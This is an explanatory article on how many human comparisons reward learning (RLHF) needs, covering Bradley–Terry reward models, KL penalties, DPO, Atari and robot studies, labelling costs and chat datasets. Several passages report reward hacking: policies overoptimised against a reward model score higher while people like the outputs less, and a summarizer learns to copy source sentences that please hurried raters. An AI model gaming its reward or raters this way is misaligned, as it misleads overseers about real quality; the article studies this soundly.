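# How many human judgments reward learning needs

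## How human judgments become a reward

Reward learning trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody knows how to write down as a formula. People compare two of the system's outputs and say which is better. A separate neural network learns to predict their answers, and the system then learns to produce outputs that this network scores highly. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and does more of what earns reward, so the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers of chat models use it to make answers more helpful, clearer or safer.

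The extra network saves human effort. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with video games and simulated robots, where a learner may need thousands of hours of practice, too much for people to score. So people judged less than 1% of what the learner did, and a learned model scored the rest. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used about 65,000 comparisons to train a model that summarizes Reddit posts. The counts alone can't establish whether the second task was really seventy times as demanding, but following a single comparison through the training process shows why they differ.

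### From a choice to a probability

One of the Reddit posts came from a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress. The summarizer produced two versions. Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. Summary B mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. A covers more of the post but attributes to her a doubt she never voiced; B is accurate and leaves most of the story out. Four labelers picked A and three picked B. (The researchers singled this out as a hard case. Usually one person judged each pair.)

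To turn such choices into scores, nearly everyone uses a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The function on the right is the logistic function, usually written σ. A gap of 0 gives even odds, and a gap of 1 gives A about a 73% chance. Judging by the seven labelers, A's chance in the wedding-dress case is 4 in 7, or 57%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.29. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

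Only the gap between two summaries' rewards affects the prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Adding 10 to every summary's reward would not change any prediction. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all rewards so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0.

The assumption is made for convenience. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, notes that it ignores how preferences drift while people are labelling, change with the framing of the question, and mix honesty, tone, length and taste, all of which the model reduces to one number. People still use the formula because it gives a simple rule for training.

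### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is the network that produces r. For language tasks, researchers start from a language model that can already read and write, and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt x, with w the output the rater preferred and l the one the rater rejected, each comparison contributes a loss of

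$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, w) - r(x, l)\big)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is ordinary logistic regression applied to reward differences.

| Predicted gap, r(A) − r(B) | Chance that the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
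| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A label pushes on the gap with a strength equal to the probability the model had given to the other answer. At a gap of 1 in A's favor, a vote for A pushes with strength 0.27 and a vote for B with strength 0.73. A label that the model had already rated as likely therefore changes it little, which is one reason the number of labels is an incomplete measure of how much the model learns from them.

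For a robot or a game, the model assigns a reward to each moment, and the score of a short video clip is the sum of those rewards. A tie counts as half a vote for each side. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. This assumption caps any predicted preference at 95%. The basic method has hardly changed since. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model fitted with the same loss in a single pass over its human comparisons, and longer training did not improve it.

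### Training the policy

The goal is to improve the policy, the network that chooses the robot's movements or writes the summary. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. No person takes part in this loop. Stiennon and colleagues ran it for a million summaries, roughly fifteen for every comparison their labelers had made.

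Left alone, the policy would drift towards strange text that happens to score well. So most projects subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the policy's probability of writing y in answer to x, π with the subscript "start" is the same probability before this training began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy now gives a summary 1,000 times its original probability, the logarithm of that ratio is 6.9, and the penalty is 0.35 at the β of 0.05 that Stiennon's group used. The average of this logarithm over everything the policy writes is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

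The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues also used it to keep text continuations as coherent as the original language model's. They asked raters to judge only style, so no labels were needed to teach coherence.

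As far as anyone has measured, the penalty cannot repair a faulty reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, at any distance from the starting policy, true quality was the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Two shortcuts avoid parts of this pipeline. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to the penalised problem: the best policy takes each output's starting probability, multiplies it by e to the power r/β, and rescales. Read backwards, this means that every policy implies a reward, equal to β log(π/π_start) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a difference between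 two outputs that term cancels, and differences are all that Bradley–Terry needs. Putting the implied reward into the loss gives

$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(l \mid x)}\right)$$

and one can train the policy on the comparisons directly. DPO saves computation and trouble. It still needs the comparisons.

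Best-of-n keeps the reward model but skips training the policy. It draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Its distance from the starting policy is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for n = 64. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built *WebGPT*, a model that answers questions by browsing the web. Raters preferred its best-of-64 answers to its ordinary ones 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, raters preferred its answers to the ordinary ones 58% of the time. The same labels can therefore yield different gains depending on how they are used.

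### What a label count leaves out

A judgment can compare more than two options. Ziegler and colleagues had raters pick the best of four continuations, so that reading the prompt once gave more than one comparison. Each answer shows that the rater preferred one continuation to the other three, but not how those three rank among themselves. The study's 5,000 judgments therefore cover up to 20,000 outputs, and treating them as equivalent to 5,000 pairwise judgments is misleading. In the loss, the probability of the chosen option becomes its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four.

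Other projects ask raters how much better one answer is than another, on a scale of five or eight points. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that developers usually reduce these grades to "A" or "B" before training. Some products collect only a thumbs up or down on a single answer. In specialist work, the alternative to comparing is often a rubric, a written list of criteria that the rater scores one by one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had practising lawyers judge the same AI-written legal work both ways. Comparisons took less than half as long and came much closer to the quality ranking that the researchers had built into the work. The result covers only 30 tasks and one set of rubrics, but it suggests that the extra time spent on rubric scoring does not necessarily yield more information.

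One rating session can also produce many training examples. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers and 455 seconds if they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. The researchers could build about ten training pairs from each session with marked passages, so the second method produced about ten times as many pairs for 9% more rater time. In other cases, some judgments are not used for training at all. Of the roughly 21,500 comparisons for WebGPT, 16,000 were used to train the final reward models and the rest were used for testing.

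Time per judgment varies the most. The robot and game clips lasted one or two seconds, and raters answered in three to five. Judging a pair of chat responses took just under a minute on average in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), and about six minutes when raters also explained their reasoning aloud. WebGPT's raters, who had to check each claim against its references, took ten minutes. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts in 44 occupations compared finished pieces of professional work, and each comparison took over an hour. Those judgments were used to evaluate models, not to train a reward. Collecting 65,000 of them, as was done for the Reddit summaries, would take one full-time expert more than thirty years.

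The number of labels can be a poor guide to the hours of work they take. Christiano and colleagues put 5,000 labels at about five hours of work. WebGPT's 21,500 labels, at ten minutes each, come to nearly 3,600 hours, which is about seven hundred times the labour for about four times as many labels.

The five hours cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, well under a cent per label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 10 to 70 cents per comparison. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates 1.30 dollars for a commissioned chat comparison, counting only the rater's pay. The lawyers' judgments average about 16 dollars each, a notional figure because many of the lawyers worked for free. Commercial prices include a good deal besides labelling. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about 500,000 dollars, and expects buyers to throw out much of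 the early batches while both sides work out what they want. The number of labels hardly constrained the games research, where the computing for one run cost nearly as much as the raters, but in law or medicine it may determine whether a project happens.

### Enough for what?

Even with the units straight, a budget is only "enough" relative to some test, and the published studies use at least four.

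Games and simulated robotics tasks often have a true reward, such as the score, that researchers can hide from the learner. There are then enough comparisons if a policy trained on them does nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. This is the cleanest test, but it is unavailable in the cases where reward learning would be useful. For example, no formula for a good backflip existed, so the researchers judged the learned backflip by watching it.

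For language, the usual test is whether people prefer the trained model's outputs to those of the starting model, or to text written by humans. A model trained on few judgments can pass this test because the starting model may be easy to beat. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to test a model with the same pool of raters who trained it. Success then shows that the model has learned to please those raters, including through any shortcuts that work on them.

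A cheaper test is to measure how often the reward model predicts human choices it has not seen. The highest possible score is well below 100%, because labelers disagree. Two of Stiennon's labelers gave the same answer 72% of the time, which implies that no predictor could match a single labeler's answer on more than about 83% of pairs. An accuracy of 75% might therefore be mediocre or close to the limit, depending on the raters. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because it only indirectly measures what people care about, how the policy behaves after training.

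The hardest test of a reward model is whether it still predicts human judgments after a policy has been heavily optimised against it. Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimisation against one of their reward models improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the model's scores kept rising but labelers liked the summaries less, until the scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences. The number of labels was the same throughout. A number of labels that is enough for best-of-8 may therefore be far too small for a long run of reinforcement learning, and a label count is hard to use without the amount of optimisation.

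### Simulated raters

Testing this with people would be expensive, because plotting how quality changes with the number of labels requires training many reward models and collecting more judgments to measure each result. Many studies therefore replace the human with a simulated rater, a program that answers every comparison according to a reward the researchers already know. For games, Christiano and colleagues used the real score. For text, Gao and colleagues took a large reward model, itself trained on human judgments, and treated its output as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, and could then use the gold model to measure the quality of any policy without collecting more human judgments.

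The drawback is that a simulated rater is unusually easy to learn from. Gao's always chose the output with the higher gold score, however small the difference, whereas people would split between two near-identical answers. Its labels contain no mistakes from fatigue or misreading and no disagreements between raters. They also all come from a single consistent reward that the smaller model is trying to learn, and both networks share the same basic design. Human preferences may not have such a reward behind them, though Bradley–Terry assumes they do.

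A few experiments compare real raters with simulated ones. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that real raters were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient, except in one task where they did better. The instructions for that task asked them to favour a robot that stayed upright, which was useful guidance that the official reward conveyed less well. Ziegler and colleagues simulated a rater who wanted cheerful text, using a program that had learned to recognise positive product reviews. They needed 20,000 to 60,000 queries to train a policy nearly as well as with direct access to the program's scores. They then trained a policy on 5,000 judgments from people, and raters preferred it 77% of the time to one trained on the program's measure of cheerfulness. The simulation had measured how many queries it takes to learn the program's scoring, which did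 not quite match what people meant by cheerful.

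## Learning a reward from scratch in games and robot tasks

Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model from random weights, so everything it learned about a task had to come from the comparisons. They used only 700 comparisons per task for simulated robots and 5,500 per game for Atari. This was enough for nearly all the robot tasks and some of the Atari games, but far too few for other Atari games.

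### Seven hundred comparisons for a simulated robot

The robot experiments covered eight standard tasks in a physics simulator, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards or keeping a pendulum upright on a cart. Contractors who knew nothing about the method rated six of the tasks, working from a one- or two-sentence description of each, and one of the researchers rated the other two. With 700 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make, the policies came close to those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated rater, they did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for movements that usually lead to reward. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, while the simulated results are averages of five runs.

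The tasks needed few judgments because their rewards are simple. For the running robot called Cheetah, raters were told that it should move to the right as fast as possible, which a rater can see in a second and a half. The reward model received positions and speeds directly as numbers, and the true reward was at most a second-degree polynomial in those numbers. If 20 numbers described a robot, for example, such a polynomial would have 230 coefficients that could affect a comparison. Most would be zero in practice, and 700 answers would narrow them down considerably. The researchers had also removed the penalty for using too much force, the one part of the standard rewards that raters could not see.

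New behaviours needed about as many comparisons as the standard tasks, whose rewards were known formulas. Besides the backflip, the researchers taught Cheetah to run on one leg with 800 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, they used about 1,300 to teach a car to stay level with the other traffic, although changes of scenery confused it. They did the rating themselves and judged success by eye, so these results are demonstrations more than measurements. The number of labels needed seems to depend more on how easily a rater and a small network can recognise the goal in a short clip than on whether anyone could have written the goal down.

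### Why Atari cost more

In the Atari games, the reward model received only pixels, four small grey frames at a time, with the score blacked out. It had to learn from comparisons alone what a ball or an enemy ship looks like, as well as which events are good. Rewards are also rarer in many games than in the robot tasks. A running robot earns some reward at every instant, but two short game clips often both contain no points, so the rater can only call a tie.

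With 3,300 comparisons from a simulated rater that always answered correctly, the method matched or came close to training on the real score in Pong and in BeamRider, a shooting game. It reached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never reached it in Space Invaders or Breakout. With 5,500 comparisons per game from real raters, it mostly did as well as with the simulated rater or slightly worse. It did better with real raters in Enduro, where a learner that moves at random hardly ever overtakes another car and so hardly ever scores. The raters gave credit for getting closer to overtaking, and the resulting policy beat the one trained on the real score with the same algorithm.

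Q\*bert and Breakout failed for different reasons. In Q\*bert, a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. The policy trained with human raters never cleared the first level, and Christiano's group suspected that the short clips were hard to follow. The simulated rater used the score directly instead of relying on the clips, so the problem was probably what people could see.

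In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, training with a simulated rater also failed. The policy scored about 20, or 50 with enough labels, so more careful human raters would not have fixed the problem. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) points to one cause, which is that the score depends heavily on whether the learner happens to find the trick of tunnelling through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Raters compare clips, so they can't reward this trick until it appears in one.

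The number of labels needed also depends heavily on the algorithm that trains the policy. Ibarz and colleagues changed this algorithm but kept the reward model's design. With simulated raters, the Breakout score rose from 20 points with 5,500 labels to 100 with 6,800, while the BeamRider score fell from 10,000 to 3,000. Changing the number of labels without changing the algorithm usually made less difference.

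Comparisons have a further weakness in games: they show which clip is better but not by how much. If one clip earns 10 points and another 11, the label is the same as if the second had earned 100. The reward model can learn the size of the difference only through a chain of comparisons involving clips that happen to score in between. In Seaquest, the policy shot enemies but never learned to bring divers to the surface, partly because the labels did not show how much more the divers were worth.

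### What demonstrations added

Ibarz's group tried to make up for these weaknesses by having an expert play each game first. The policy began by imitating the expert and then improved through comparisons. The full budget was 6,800 labels, and the researchers also tried a half, a quarter and a sixth of it. People gave the labels only in runs that used demonstrations and had a budget of 6,800 or 3,400. At the researchers' assumed rate of 750 labels an hour, those budgets take about 9 and 4.5 hours. The demonstrations took less time, between 12 and 84 minutes of play per game, over three to nine episodes.

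Demonstrations helped most clearly in games where points are hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, simulated comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress, however many were used. A learner that starts at random almost never scores in these games, so almost every pair is a tie. In Q\*bert, demonstrations plus about 1,100 simulated labels beat 6,800 labels without demonstrations. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, often a single episode, helped a good deal.

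Demonstrations also yielded labels without additional human judgments. After the policy had learned to imitate the expert but before it learned from any comparisons, the researchers paired clips of its play with clips of the expert's and recorded the expert as the winner. This increased the initial set of comparisons from 500 to 1,500. The extra labels helped in games that are hard to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the expert had not tunneled through the bricks. In Enduro, the expert played poorly, so imitation itself held the policy back.

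With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. But runs with human comparisons did clearly worse than runs with simulated ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because raters rewarded behavior that earns no points, such as staying alive.

The same project tried to reduce the number of labels needed by reusing parts of a network trained on photographs in the reward model. This helped slightly in a few games. Training on unlabelled frames did not help much either. In 2018, at least for Atari, there was little useful visual knowledge to transfer to the reward model.

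### Getting more from the same answers

Later work on simulated robots found ways to use fewer human judgments. PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) first lets the robot explore without any reward, so that the first comparisons show behaviours worth telling apart. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE also recomputes the rewards for all stored experience and trains the policy on it again. Its successors also trained on unlabelled pairs. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) instead trained the reward model on related tasks beforehand, so that human judgments were needed only to adapt it to the new task.

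A 2023 paper by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changes which clips the rater sees. Ordinarily each question shows two fresh clips. In this method each new clip meets the best one so far. If the rater preferred B to A and then C to B, the program adds "C over A" without asking. With N answers the expected number of usable pairs is

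$$2\left(N + 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{N+1} \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

which comes to about 16 pairs for 10 answers and 192 for 100, so the yield approaches two pairs per answer. The gain rests on the assumption that preferences are consistent and correctly recorded. If the rater wrongly picks C over B, the program may add further wrong pairs on the strength of it.

The paper's comparison budgets also show that the figure of 700 does not apply to every simulated robot task. A simulated rater gave all the answers in this table. The first five rows show the true reward earned, and the last three show the success rate.

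| Task | Comparisons | Fresh pairs | Against the best so far | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 200 | 690 | 739 | 887 |
| Two-legged walker, walk | 400 | 863 | 908 | 957 |
| Four-legged robot, walk | 1,000 | 354 | 729 | 843 |
| One-legged robot, hop | 4,000 | 26 | 100 | 274 |
| Humanoid, walk | 40,000 | 114 | 164 | 273 |
| Robot arm, open a window | 1,000 | 56% | 71% | 100% |
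| Robot arm, use a hammer | 10,000 | 31% | 49% | 92% |
| Robot arm, open a drawer | 20,000 | 65% | 90% | 100% |

The researchers chose these budgets, so they are not minimums. Even so, the humanoid had two hundred times as many comparisons as Cheetah, and its result was much further from what the true reward achieves. On the four-legged robot, changing the questions doubled the result without requiring more answers.

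Hwang and colleagues also ran Cheetah with 35 real participants. Five of them trained it from scratch with 200 answers, and comparing against the best clip so far earned 48% more reward than comparing fresh pairs. The other thirty gave only 20 answers each, to adjust models already trained on a simulated rater's answers. Comparing against the best clip did better there too. The count of 20 excludes the simulated answers, which required a known reward.

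The group then used a physical robot arm that had to place a block on a target. They trained the policy in simulation, gave it a fresh reward model, and continued on the real arm for 3,000 steps with 800 comparisons. The arm succeeded 34% of the time with fresh pairs and 51% with the new method. This shows that 800 comparisons can work on real hardware, but the main paper does not state whether people or a program answered them, so it is unclear whether the result holds with human raters.

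### Rewards from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which learn from huge numbers of captioned images, now provide the outside knowledge that Ibarz's group lacked in 2018. Some of these models can measure how well a picture matches a sentence, and that measurement can serve directly as a reward. For example, the user writes "pole vertically upright on top of the cart", and the reward is higher the more closely each camera image matches that description. The task then needs no comparisons. In practice, though, such rewards are noisy, and small changes in the picture can distort them.

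Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, reduce the noise with facts about the task that hold whatever the reward is. A pole leaning left is as bad as one leaning right, so they train the model to give mirror images the same reward and upside-down images a different one. For a car climbing a hill, where no such symmetry exists, they train it so that the reward changes in proportion to the car's position and speed. They then measured how many comparisons an otherwise identical model needed to do as well without these rules:

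- about 670 for the car on the hill;
- about 5,600 for balancing the pole;
- about 8,800 for a robot hand turning a cube;
- about 13,500 for an arm reaching for a target.

A program made the comparisons using the true reward, although the paper describes the results as savings in human labelling. The program compared consecutive single frames, which usually look almost alike, and Christiano's group had found single frames much less informative than clips. That group's version of the pole task took at most 700 clip comparisons, though with a different learner that received numbers instead of images. Koussios and colleagues also first trained their main models on the true reward until the models could partly solve each task. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how many judgments a person would be spared. Someone also has to choose the rules for each task, and using them increased training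 time on the cube from 29 hours to 63.

A vision-language model can replace the human rater in choosing between two images. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) tested two fairly small models on simulated robot-arm tasks, with 10,000 image pairs per task. The answers were right 75% of the time for opening a microwave and 48% for opening a drawer, where always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. On four of the seven tasks, the model chose the second image more than 80% of the time, regardless of what it showed.

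Labels this poor would make a bad reward, so Müller and Kudenko use them only as hints. The robot still receives a true reward for finishing the task. On top of it comes a shaping term,

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ is the learned estimate of how promising a situation is, s and s′ are the situations before and after an action, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Leaving the discount aside, these terms cancel over a whole episode except for the value of the starting situation, which the robot cannot influence. The best policy therefore stays the best however wrong the labels are, and bad labels can only slow learning down. In a test with a programmed rater of adjustable accuracy, labels began to speed up learning reliably once about 60% were right. When the researchers added the learned reward directly instead, it interfered with learning on three of the five tasks they plotted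 first. The protection depends on having a true signal of success, and for something like the backflip there is none.

### Counting minutes

Query counts are a poor way to compare a glance at a video frame with a choice between two clips. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) therefore timed a real person. The aim was to learn a simulated car race without ever crashing during training. They first trained a network on recorded drives until it could imitate the game. A user drove in this imitation for five minutes, deliberately making some mistakes, and then labelled clips of the driving.

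| What the person did | Seconds per answer | Answers for the best model | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated single moments, from computer-generated clips | 1.7 | 3,675 | 102 min |
| Rated single moments, from the user's own driving | 1.7 | 2,205 | 61 min |
| Compared two clips | 7.1 | 500 | 59 min |
| Compared two clips and marked unsafe ones | 7.9 | 500 | 66 min |

Comparing clips required less than a quarter as many answers as rating moments of the same driving, but took the person just as long. Comparisons produced a better driver in that time. Marking unsafe clips added less than a second per answer and significantly reduced driving on the grass, with some loss of speed. The first method in the table also kept the person waiting about four hours while the computer generated clips, a wait that isn't included in the number of answers or the labelling time.

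Harder versions of the race needed more comparisons. The researchers used 1,000 when the track had potholes and 1,500 when it had both potholes and other cars. Each answer also took longer, so at the measured speeds labelling time rose from about one hour to 2.4 hours and then 3.8 hours. Some of the extra comparisons replaced pairs that the rater had to skip because the imitation game produced garbled pictures. Even in the simplest version, when a second person labelled the same 600 pairs, both people skipped 172 of them. The car trained on the second person's answers scored about as well as the car trained on the first person's.

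An hour of labelling is close to what Christiano's group needed for a robot nine years earlier, although here the learner worked from images and never practised in the real game. This required Kazantzidis and colleagues to record 600 drives before labelling began, and 800 for the hardest version. If each drive took half a minute, as in the imitation game, recording 600 would take five hours at the keyboard.

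## Learning a reward on top of a language model

In the Atari games, the reward model had to learn from comparisons what a ball looks like before it could learn anything about good play. A reward model for text starts as a copy of a language model already trained to predict the text of millions of web pages. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For any text, this network computes 1,280 numbers that describe it, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Only the weights in that sum start at random. Training also adjusts the rest of the network, but that part can already distinguish cheerful prose from gloomy prose, because the difference helps in predicting the next word. Human judgments are mainly needed to show which of these qualities people want and how much of one they would trade for another.

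Stiennon and colleagues tested how well reward models trained on ordinary pairs of Reddit post summaries could judge other kinds of pairs. In one test, they took human-written summaries and reversed the roles of the people in them, so that whoever did something now had it done to them. The model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the original higher 97% of the time, and the one with 1.3 billion did so 93% of the time. The larger model also correctly predicted which of two news summaries a rater would choose 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% at which raters agreed with each other, although its training included no judgments of news summaries.

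### Five thousand judgments of style

Ziegler's group began with style. GPT-2 continued excerpts from books, and raters picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations or, in another task, the most "vividly descriptive". After 5,000 such choices, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Quadrupling the labels to 20,000 hardly helped. The 20,000-label models won by 52 to 48 and 53 to 47, which could be chance, especially as the researchers had no measure of how much results vary between training runs. Results got worse only below 5,000. (With a simulated rater, Gao's group found hardly any learning below about 2,000 comparisons.)

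The labels were also noisy. When the researchers and the hired raters judged the same sets of four cheerful continuations, they picked the same one 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Yet the group's simulated rater for cheerfulness had to answer 20,000 to 60,000 queries. Part of the gap comes from the network used in that experiment, which had only 124 million parameters. Much of it probably comes from the test, because the simulated runs had to come close to training on the true score, while the runs with people only had to produce text that raters liked. For that, 5,000 choices worked about as well as 20,000. The same goal can therefore appear to need four to twelve times as many judgments under a stricter test.

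### Sixty thousand judgments and a habit of copying

Ziegler's group also trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using 15,000, 30,000 or 60,000 labels. Five raters answered each question in a 5% subset and one rater answered each of the others, so 60,000 labels cover only about 50,000 different questions. Three raters then compared the finished models' summaries of each of 1,024 Reddit posts and 1,024 news articles, and a majority vote decided which summary was better.

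| The 60,000-label model against | Wins on Reddit posts | Wins on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before this training | 96% | 91% |
| The 15,000-label model | 79% | 47% |
| The 30,000-label model | 40% | 62% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The 60,000-label model lost to the 30,000-label model on Reddit posts and to the 15,000-label model on news. ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, rose with the number of labels on Reddit, but on news the 15,000-label model scored highest. The results are too noisy to show how much the later labels helped.

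The last two rows of the table are more worrying. The model nearly always beat human writers, but it lost to simply copying the first three sentences, which requires no labels. The model had also learned to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, though it chose them with some skill. For example, it repeated a post's first three words 28% of the time overall, but almost never when the post opened with "hi" or "so". Copying also helped keep its summaries accurate. The researchers found 26 of 30 of its Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries.

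The instructions told raters to penalize errors and redundancy but did not mention copying. Raters can quickly check whether a sentence appears in the source, and the researchers suspected that some checked little else. With more labels from the same raters, the reward model would only have learned the same preference more precisely.

Stiennon's project used about as many labels, 65,000, and avoided this. Its models were larger and started from one that already imitated human summaries. It also sent out comparisons in large batches instead of continuously during training, which left time to check the raters' work. Researchers trained each rater, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters then beat the human-written summaries 61% of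 the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate them. The 61% is better evidence of quality than the copying model's 96%, because it comes from raters who wanted what the researchers wanted. The two projects differed in too many ways to credit the better labels alone.

### What eight times the labels buys

Stiennon's group also trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and checked how often each predicted a rater's choice. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8.

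Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons takes 56,000 more and raises accuracy by about 3.3 points. Guessing gives 50%, and disagreement between raters limits any predictor here to about 83%, so the gain is about a tenth of the usable range. Each doubling adds about 1.1 points, but the first takes 8,000 new comparisons, the second 16,000 and the third 32,000. If the trend continued, another 3.3 points would take 448,000 more.

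Using a larger network is often cheaper than collecting more judgments. Doubling the network's size helps as much as about 1.6 (1.8/1.1) doublings of the data, or roughly tripling the number of labels. Moving from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters should add about 4.3 points, more than the whole eightfold increase in judgments. The larger network requires more computing time, while the full set of comparisons took thousands of hours of human work.

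These gains are in predicting choices, not in summary quality, and they come from one kind of text. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), on Anthropic's early chat work, also found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of data or model size, but it notes that some data, including Stiennon's, follow more complicated patterns.

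### Published budgets for chat

For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows written instructions, about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the reward model learned from 33,000 prompts, each with four to nine answers ranked by preference. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the total is between 198,000 and 1.2 million.

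Those pairs aren't independent. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, and 19 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. A ranking of nine therefore holds at most about 19 comparisons' worth of information, and a ranking of four at most about 5. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, this redundancy caused the reward model to overfit, or memorise its training data, after a single pass. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

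Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model and at every turn chose the more helpful of two replies or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that this produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 2.9 million examples for Meta's Llama 2, with accuracy still improving at that point, but does not say how many of them Meta had commissioned itself. Lambert reports that Meta collected its data in 14 stages, because judgments of an old model's answers lose value as the model changes.

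*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) puts NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset at about 7,000 comparisons. Several trained annotators rated each answer under specific guidelines, and NVIDIA checked that their ratings agreed.

| Dataset | Size | What one item is |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless (2022) | 86,000 | A choice between two replies |
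| Llama 2 (2023) | 2.9 million | A training example; share commissioned by Meta not given |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 7,000 | A pair of answers, each rated by several people |
| Chatbot Arena releases | 55,000 and 100,000 | A vote by a visitor to a site that ranks chatbots |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) | Fewer than 500,000 | A pair that a person checked, often with search or AI tools |

The Skywork figure is an upper limit. The team made 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or around 100,000 in total.

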